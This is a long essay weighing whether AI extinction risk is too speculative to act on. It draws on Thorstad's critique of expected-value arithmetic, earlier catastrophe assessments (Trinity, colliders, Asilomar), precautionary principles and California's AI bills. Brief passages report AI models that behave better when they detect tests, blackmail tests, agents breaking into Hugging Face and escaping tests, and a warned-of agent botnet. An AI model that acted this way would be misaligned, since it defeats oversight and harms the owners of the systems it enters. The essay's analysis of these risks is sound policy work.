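| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 10 quadrillion future people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 1 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 10,000 |
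| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.0000008 | 1 |

GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on mosquito nets could save a life. By that standard, even a government that counted only people alive now should pay up to $400 billion to reduce the risk by 1 percentage point. But a donor whose $5,000 reduced the risk by one in a trillion would do far more good by buying nets, unless she counted future people. In the last row, the reduction equals the probability that Pascal assigned to the mugger's claim, and it still counts as saving a life.

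Counting future people also changes how much society should give up to reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would delay new treatments, and 6 million people would die as a result. If we count only people alive now, the delay must reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points to save lives overall. If we also count 10 quadrillion future people, a reduction of more than 6 in 10 billion is enough. So two people who agree about the danger could still disagree about whether to slow down, because only one of them counts future people.

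Some philosophers deny that creating happy people makes the world better, so they would reject the last column entirely. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count, but disputes the arithmetic. He points out that most of those 10 quadrillion people will exist only if humanity survives millions of centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving 10 million centuries, humanity would need the risk to stay at around two in a million per century. Yet many people who use such figures put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. People alive today can also do very little about dangers in the year 500,000.

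Even if humanity survives one danger, it still faces the others. If the risk of extinction were 20 per cent in every century, humanity could expect to last about five centuries. With a billion lives per century, that is 5 billion lives instead of 10 quadrillion. Reducing this century's risk by one in 100 million would then save about 50 lives, not 100 million. If the risk were 1 per cent per century, it would save about 1,000. The argument from future generations therefore gets weaker the more dangerous someone thinks every century will be, because fewer future lives are at stake.

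Thorstad applies this to a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion on preventing biological disasters. In one of their models, each year of life saved would cost $18 to $50. Thorstad raises this to between $35,000 and $100,000 by allowing for a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century and counting only the reduction in risk this century. With a 1 per cent risk per century, the cost would be $1,800 to $5,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. He adds that the population may fall well below a billion, which would further reduce the number of future lives. The final version of his paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024), concludes that such corrections might reduce the value of preventing existential catastrophe enough to threaten the case for working on it.

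Defenders of the larger calculation can reply that the risk may not stay high. If humanity survives a few dangerous centuries, it might learn to protect itself and last a very long time. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk will soon fall to one in a million per century. If it does, humanity could expect to last roughly a million centuries. Even after allowing for the 99 per cent chance that it doesn't, the reduction that was worth 50 lives would be worth about 100,000.

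This reply is legitimate, but nearly all of the 100,000 lives come from a possibility that the person making the calculation considers very unlikely. The figures for people alive now don't depend on that possibility, and Thorstad's objections don't affect them.

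## How were earlier hypothetical catastrophes assessed?

Scientists have several times had to decide whether to go ahead with work that some people feared might cause an unprecedented disaster. Physicists faced this decision with the first atomic bomb and later with two particle colliders, and biologists faced it when they learned to move genes between species. Each time, they found ways to study the danger without waiting for it to happen.

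### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy if they fuse. A bomb might heat the air enough to start this reaction, which might then spread by heating the air around it until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, was worried enough to go to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

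Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, checked the idea. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that the reaction had looked "just incredibly unlikely". Teller later gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski, who studied it in more detail at the Los Alamos laboratory.

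The physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to the air with the energy the air would lose. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only at enormous temperatures. At those temperatures, electrons in the air give off X-rays, which carry energy away instead of heating the next layer of air. If the losses are greater than the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out, however hot it starts.

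Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere in a secret report in August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a very high rate and made the most dangerous assumption wherever else they were unsure. Even so, the energy losses always exceeded the gains. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at more than 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that reaching such temperatures would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. The plutonium core of the first bomb was about 9 centimetres across.

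That bomb had exploded in the Trinity test in July 1945, a year before the report. The physicists already had Bethe's estimate and Konopinski's early work, but Physics Today points out that they had no experimental data on the reactions involved, so they couldn't call ignition impossible. Three months after the test, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions had depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Bethe had no doubts, and spent the test worrying that a part he had helped to design wouldn't work.

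The odds often quoted for this episode are doubtful. The writer Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he had approved the test after calculating the chance of disaster. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, while other accounts say three in a million, which is about nine times as high. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. Konopinski and his colleagues had argued that the reaction couldn't sustain itself, without giving odds.

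But they mentioned a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California concluded that no explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. They calculated that making the oceans burn would require increasing the concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, twentyfold and then setting off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

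### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes atomic nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a lump of hypothetical strange matter. If strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it consumed the planet.

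The main reply was that such collisions already happen. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, and many of them have more energy than any collider can produce. Physicists had used this argument since 1983 against another fear, that a collision might make empty space collapse into a different state.

The argument is simple and strong, but it has two gaps. One is that when a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving fast, so a strangelet might pass through the Moon without doing any harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and the debris can be almost at rest, which gives a strangelet much more time to react with the matter around it. One team of physicists therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up inside newly formed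 stars and make them explode. From the number of exploding stars astronomers see, the team calculated that RHIC had less than a two in a billion chance per year of making a dangerous strangelet.

This is an upper limit, not an estimate, but it would still allow up to 13 deaths a year on average in a world of 6.5 billion people. Kent also found that different versions of the calculation and Brookhaven's safety report had misstated some of the probabilities.

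The other gap is that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. They used the Earth's age to get around the problem. If disasters of this kind were common, few places would survive for long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that the risk from colliders was less than one in a trillion per year. As far as anyone can tell, the collider was safe, but part of the reasoning that justified switching it on was wrong.

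The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up near Geneva in 2008, raised a different fear, that its collisions might produce tiny black holes. Most physicists assumed that any such black hole would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had ever seen one do so. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore built a safety argument with three layers:

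- Several different theories predict that tiny black holes decay quickly.
- If they don't decay, the ones that cosmic rays make should keep an electric charge, and so should have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago.
- If they neither decay nor keep their charge, they would either eat the Earth too slowly to matter or eat dense stars quickly. Astronomers can see dense stars that are far too old for that.

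They concluded that there was no significant risk. Their argument is better than a single calculation because someone who finds a mistake in one layer still has to refute the others.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* uses the colliders to show how much difference a possible flaw in a safety argument can make. Its formula is:

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

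Suppose a report's argument implies a one in a billion chance of disaster. Suppose also that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the overall chance of disaster. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the overall chance is about 1,000 times what the report claimed.

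The answer depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is the hardest part to estimate. The next table keeps the report's figure and the one in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet calculation needed about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent.

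Nuclear physicists had themselves made a serious mistake of this kind. In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, a hydrogen bomb that its Los Alamos designers expected to yield between 4 and 8 megatons yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers had underestimated the explosion by a factor of at least 1.9, whereas losses exceeded gains by a factor of only 1.6 at the highest temperatures in the 1946 report. The comparison is a little unfair, because the report used assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger, but it shows that experts can be badly wrong about physics they know well.

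Ord and his colleagues then ask what would justify running the LHC. Suppose people would accept up to 1,000 deaths on average. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it were flawed would have to be below about 0.15 per cent. They think it would be too bold to assume this without further argument.

A physicist could reply that a flaw in the safety argument would not create a black hole that could destroy the Earth. It would leave us where we were before anyone made the argument, when there was not much reason to think such black holes existed. This reply is reasonable, but it is a claim about the prior probability of such black holes, and that claim needs its own defence.

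The formula doesn't make every activity look dangerous. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but it is just as likely that *not* dropping it would, so the two possibilities cancel out. People can also reduce the risk of a flaw by adding separate arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did. If a second argument also has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, independently of the first, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In practice the flaws may be related, because physicists tend to learn the same theories and share blind spots. Ord and his colleagues suggest asking a separate team to try to prove that the danger is real.

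### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Other scientists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer, and he put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. The experiments included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and adding the DNA of animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

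In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume their research. They couldn't calculate how likely a new bacterium was to cause an epidemic, so they sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched the precautions to the danger. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued detailed rules along these lines in 1976.

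Biologists then tested their fears. Researchers put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Other studies showed that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. In 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium that picked up such a gene by accident would seldom be able to use it. The institutes relaxed the rules in stages from 1979.

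The precautions made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team studying the gene for human insulin had to work in a military laboratory in England because American rules required the strictest containment. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it and thought the alarm had been a mistake. He may have been right about the danger, but nobody had the results of the mouse experiments in 1974. The Asilomar organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so the later evidence that accidents were unlikely did not cover deliberate misuse.

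### Should AI meet the standard of the bomb scientists?

After the warnings of September 2026, some people cited the physicists of 1942 as a model. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability, and that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction. The article praises Bethe and his colleagues because they "investigated an existential hypothesis until the evidence could bear the weight of the decision". It says that AI differs from the bomb in obvious ways but that the same discipline should apply.

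The article criticises an essay of 12 September by Dario Amodei. He warned that in as little as six months to a year, large numbers of AI agents might seize control of much of the internet by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. The article agrees that this deserves serious investigation, but applies the Sagan standard to it.

The history supports the call for investigation better than it supports the title. Nobody demanded extraordinary evidence from Teller. He had a rough calculation with bad assumptions, and other physicists set out to check whether he was right. Their evidence had to support the decision to explode the bomb. If AI companies followed their example, they would have to do most of the work of investigating the risk themselves, before building a more powerful system.

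Teller's colleagues could check his warning because he named a particular reaction between particular nuclei, and Bethe could calculate whether it would happen. By contrast, *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon admitting that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" for how AI would end humanity. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi". Amodei's botnet is more like Teller's reaction, because researchers can estimate how many computers share a weakness, how fast agents could break into them and how fast the owners could repair them. Those estimates would test his warning about the internet, but they wouldn't show what a superintelligence could do.

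The biggest difference is that the physicists had a theory that set a limit. They didn't need to imagine every way the air might catch fire, because comparing energy gains with losses covered any fire that spread by that reaction. Nobody has a comparable theory to predict what aims a training method will produce in an AI, or how capable a system can become before people lose control of it. Electricity and computer chips do limit AI, but the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a shortage of power doesn't guarantee that machines will stay less intelligent than people. The physicists could also point to billions of years of harmless cosmic-ray collisions, but nobody has ever observed a superintelligence.

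Asilomar is a closer match, because the biologists had no such theory and had to learn from cautious experiments. AI companies can similarly test weaker systems first. But some AI models appear to detect tests and behave better during them, which bacteria can't do. The biologists could also get useful results from deliberately weakened bacteria, while AI companies are competing to build the most capable systems they can.

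### Why the two sides draw opposite lessons

Many sceptics distrust the warnings because there is no theory behind them. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of extinction completely unquantifiable, but also calls it unwise to dismiss the fear altogether. The two critics of environmental doom in Breakthrough Journal add that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and that the remedies are less sweeping than either side expects. A sceptic can point out that Teller's fear faded once somebody did the calculation, and complain that people who fear superintelligence haven't offered a calculation to do.

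People who warn about superintelligence think the lack of such a calculation is the problem. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* reports that Evan Hubinger said Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of everyone dying at about 50 per cent, and doesn't expect to be able to move that figure below 10 or above 90 per cent before the outcome is settled. If he is right, people will build superintelligence without an estimate like the one Bethe made before the Trinity test.

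The formula from *Probing the Improbable* shows how the Trinity case differs from superintelligence. For Trinity, the physicists had a safety argument that was probably sound, so it didn't matter very much what would happen if it wasn't. Nobody has as good a safety argument for superintelligence, so almost the whole risk lies in the second half of the sum, the chance of disaster when there is no sound argument to rely on. Sceptics will estimate that chance as small and people who fear superintelligence will estimate it as large, because they start from different priors. The lack of a theory doesn't show which estimate is right, but it means that a developer who wants to go ahead can't avoid the question, whereas Bethe's calculation allowed the physicists to avoid it.

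## What should governments do while the evidence is incomplete?

If a government does nothing while companies build more capable systems, it lets those companies decide for everyone what to do while the evidence is incomplete.

Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work or that do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks.

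Governments have regulated both too early and too late. In 1865 the British parliament required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, and it kept strict limits in place until 1896, by which time French and German engineers were well ahead. British factory inspectors warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban asbestos completely until 1999.

More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies. It makes no policy recommendations, which may help explain how people who disagree about policy could write it together. Its writers include Sayash Kapoor, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are worthless, and Stephen Casper, who wants governments to regulate AI before the evidence is complete.

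In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues found much better evidence for some dangers than for others. Criminals already use AI for scams and hacking, but researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory to assess dangers that depend on future systems. The report judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. It drew on evidence published before December 2025, and five months after its release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack fell far short of a permanent loss of control, so it doesn't refute that judgment, but a survey of this technology can go out of date within months.

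### Better safe than sorry

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat is real. Governments adopted a weak version at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version does not specify which measures to take.

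Stronger versions of the precautionary principle also assign the burden of proof. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and declared that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear that burden. Some campaigners go further and would stop an activity until scientists show that it will do no damage.

The best-known criticism is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Sunstein accepts the weak version as a truism that is useful against people who demand certainty. He takes the strong version to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the rules are expensive. He objects that this version "leads in no direction at all", since regulating and not regulating both create risks and the principle therefore forbids both.

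Building a superintelligence might kill everyone, so the strong principle forbids it. But a ban might delay a cure for cancer, or leave the field to a less careful country, so the principle forbids a ban too. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle guides them only because they overlook some of the risks. With AI, the risks they notice depend on whether they fear superintelligence or a Chinese lead.

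Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that treats every possible risk as a reason to stop, but it doesn't show that the risks on each side are equal, so someone still has to compare them. He himself says that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which is one death on average, "deserves extremely serious attention".

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replies that the strong principle makes companies research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt, but doesn't require eliminating all risk or ignoring trade-offs. On this reading, the principle no longer forbids everything, because a regulator can approve a product that carries some risk, as drug regulators do. But the regulator then has to decide how much evidence is enough, and developers face the same difficulty with safety cases.

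### Planning for the worst case

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version of the precautionary principle. It uses the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin is often a foolish rule. Suppose one option is worth either 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another is worth either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, because 6 is better than 5, and so gives up a chance of 15 to avoid losing a single point. Gardiner therefore uses the rule only under four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists them:

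- People can't know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
- They care relatively little about anything they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who are skeptical of the risk, make the best case that AI meets the first condition. If nobody can reliably estimate the chance of extinction, a government can't simply multiply probabilities by losses and needs another way to choose.

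Extinction is unacceptable, so building superintelligence meets the third condition. But the cautious option also has to guarantee something acceptable, and a ban may not. If the least careful developer could build superintelligence in secret despite a ban, the worst outcome of a ban is also extinction. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer either option. A supporter of a ban has to show that governments could enforce it, or go back to arguing about probabilities.

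Whether AI meets the second condition depends on how long the restraint lasts. Most healthy people would lose little if the benefits of advanced AI came two years later, though someone with a fatal illness might not live to receive them. A permanent ban would give up those benefits altogether, and many people care a great deal about them.

The fourth condition raises the charge of speculation again. The philosopher David Resnik suggests that a threat is credible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as close analogies, precedents and a good fit with what is already known. Such a threat can still be very improbable. The blackmail tests and the July attack are some evidence that machines may pursue unintended aims. There is far less evidence that a machine could defeat humanity, and a sceptic can reasonably say that this part of the threat isn't yet credible enough.

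The case for using Gardiner's rule is therefore much better for a short delay than for a permanent ban. Even then, people who want to be cautious may disagree about which option is cautious. Sven Ove Hansson illustrated this with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would do some harm to the animals that drink the water. The lake might also recover without help, or die whatever anyone does. The next table gives the value of each outcome.

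| | The treatment works | The lake recovers by itself | The lake dies anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the right choice is to do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12 rather than −17. A rival rule, minimax regret, favours the choice that could fall least far short of the best one. Adding the chemical can fall short by at most 5 points and doing nothing by as much as 7, so under this rule the right choice is to add it. A law to restrain AI is rather like the iron acetate, in that it would do some harm and nobody knows whether it would save us, prove unnecessary or fail. Even a cautious government therefore has to decide which kind of mistake it most wants to avoid.

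*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule captures what careful people do, and instead offers a handful of practices from navigation. A captain in fog, for instance, can slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn rather than choose between full speed and staying in port.

### The case for waiting

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government should not ban a book because officials believe it endangers readers' souls. Forecasts of extinction are controversial too, so officials who act on them should be able to justify them to citizens with more than some experts' intuitive estimates.

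This is a strong objection to any law justified only by somebody's p(doom), but it would rule out too much if it covered every disputed forecast. Governments set interest rates, close schools in epidemics and go to war based on predictions that reasonable people reject. The principle also applies to the developers. Their belief that they can build superintelligence safely is controversial, and if they act on it and are wrong, they will take away far more freedom than any regulation would. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly answer that a company isn't a state and has no police, but the state decides whether to let the company expose other people to the risk.

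Instead of restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better at limiting damage and recovering from it. Hospitals can protect their computers, and laboratories that sell DNA can check what their customers are ordering. Such measures help whether an attack comes from a criminal, a foreign government or a machine, so governments can support them without settling how likely each one is. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, because one failure could then do enormous damage.

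Bengio and colleagues also make no recommendations, but they describe resilience as important because other safeguards will sometimes fail. Resilience is an excellent response to disasters that leave people alive to recover. It can also make some routes to extinction harder, for instance by stopping an epidemic early. But someone who fears a machine that can get around any human defence will expect resilience to delay disaster at best.

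In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, gave another reason to wait. They wrote that the risks used to justify a "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do. If a library book already explains how to make a poison, a chatbot that repeats the recipe adds little danger. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge the misuse of today's chatbots, but it helps much less with a superintelligence, because no older technology does the same thing and could serve as a comparison.

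### Who will produce the evidence?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies hold most of the information about their systems, and without a legal duty to share it they will often withhold it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers couldn't learn from the mistake.

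Companies may even have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a design flaw, an opposing lawyer may later use the email in court. If the people best placed to notice a danger have a reason to keep quiet, their silence is poor evidence that the danger isn't there.

Casper and colleagues base their proposed solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, and process rules, which limit how the developer goes about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

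They list 15 such measures. For example, governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, report serious incidents, let outsiders assess the risks, record how much computing power they use and where, and document how they would shut a system down. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute to study AI safety.

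They also accuse some people who ask for more evidence of copying the tobacco industry. They print three unlabelled quotations calling for better evidence before anyone acts, and invite readers to guess which is about AI. The quotations are hard to tell apart, though one comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about AI.

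The resemblance is a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show that the people asking for evidence about AI are wrong. By 1965 many studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco industry was denying their findings. But most of the evidence people want about superintelligence doesn't exist yet. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 proposal, including a vice-president of Meta, had undisclosed ties to companies. The proposal should have disclosed those ties, but they don't affect its argument.

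The ozone layer is a better precedent. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, though nobody had yet observed any damage. The United States banned the gases in most spray cans in 1978 but still allowed them in refrigerators. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases. The cheap step was taken on the theory alone, and the expensive one after the theory had passed a test. Like Teller, though, Molina and Rowland had named a particular reaction that others could check.

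Casper and colleagues consider two objections to their measures. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of what the rules require. The second is that reporting rules would lead to tougher ones. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence is meant to inform such decisions. Both are good answers, but a detailed report can still help a competitor or a hacker, and a small regulator may not be able to read everything it receives.

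They disagree with Bommasani's group less than it seems, mainly about whether the law should compel companies to produce the evidence. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reports and monitoring, but didn't say what governments should do to bring them about.

### Do speculative risks distract from present harms?

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud and fake pornography. *Nature*'s editors made this argument in 2023. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a milder position taken by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and said they must not distract lawmakers from more immediate problems, but it would not rule out a catastrophe.

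Swoboda and colleagues, who examined the argument from checkpoints, also set out this charge as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. Its second premise is that anything with these effects distracts people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

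Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the paper argues that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and usually play risks down. Among politicians, the paper cites Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. It concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though some trade-offs are real, since cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

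Their reply convincingly rebuts the claim that distraction is obvious, but it is less convincing as proof that distraction doesn't happen. A few examples can't show how attention would have been divided if nobody had talked about extinction. One of the researchers also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each followed by a short text. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.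 The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Everyone then answered questions about what AI might do.

The headlines about extinction made people take that danger more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. People in that experiment also thought present harms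 were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that a person can worry about both superintelligence and present harms. But a regulator with 50 inspectors has to divide them between the two, whereas people answering a survey don't have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional attention. If ten of the 50 inspectors work on superintelligence, a fifth fewer are available for present harms, unless fear of superintelligence persuades the government to hire more.

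Some measures don't require this choice. A duty to report serious incidents would cover a chatbot that encouraged suicides as well as an agent that escaped from a test. The distraction argument is stronger against projects that would be useful only if superintelligence were coming.

### What lawmakers have done

California has changed how it responds to the objection that AI risk is too speculative. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

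Several members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause such harm. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a Californian approach might well be justified but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He worried about burdening the state's companies and objected that the bill ignored smaller models that could prove just as dangerous. But he agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His objection about smaller models was a reason to pass a different, possibly broader law.

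Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. In their June 2025 report, they recommended more openness from companies, protection for whistleblowers, outside assessments and a system for reporting incidents. They also argued that lawmakers should consider harms that haven't happened yet, because people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. But that prediction rests on a well-tested theory, and there is no such theory for superintelligence.

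Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto. The largest developers must publish their plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of dangers. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law leaves out the earlier bill's requirements for outside audits and a way to shut models down. It defines a catastrophe by its size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident, so it doesn't depend on anyone's view of superintelligence.

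Lawmakers could therefore pass SB 53 without agreeing on whether the warnings are right. The drawback is that companies write their own plans, and the state can more easily punish a company for breaking its plan than for having a bad one.

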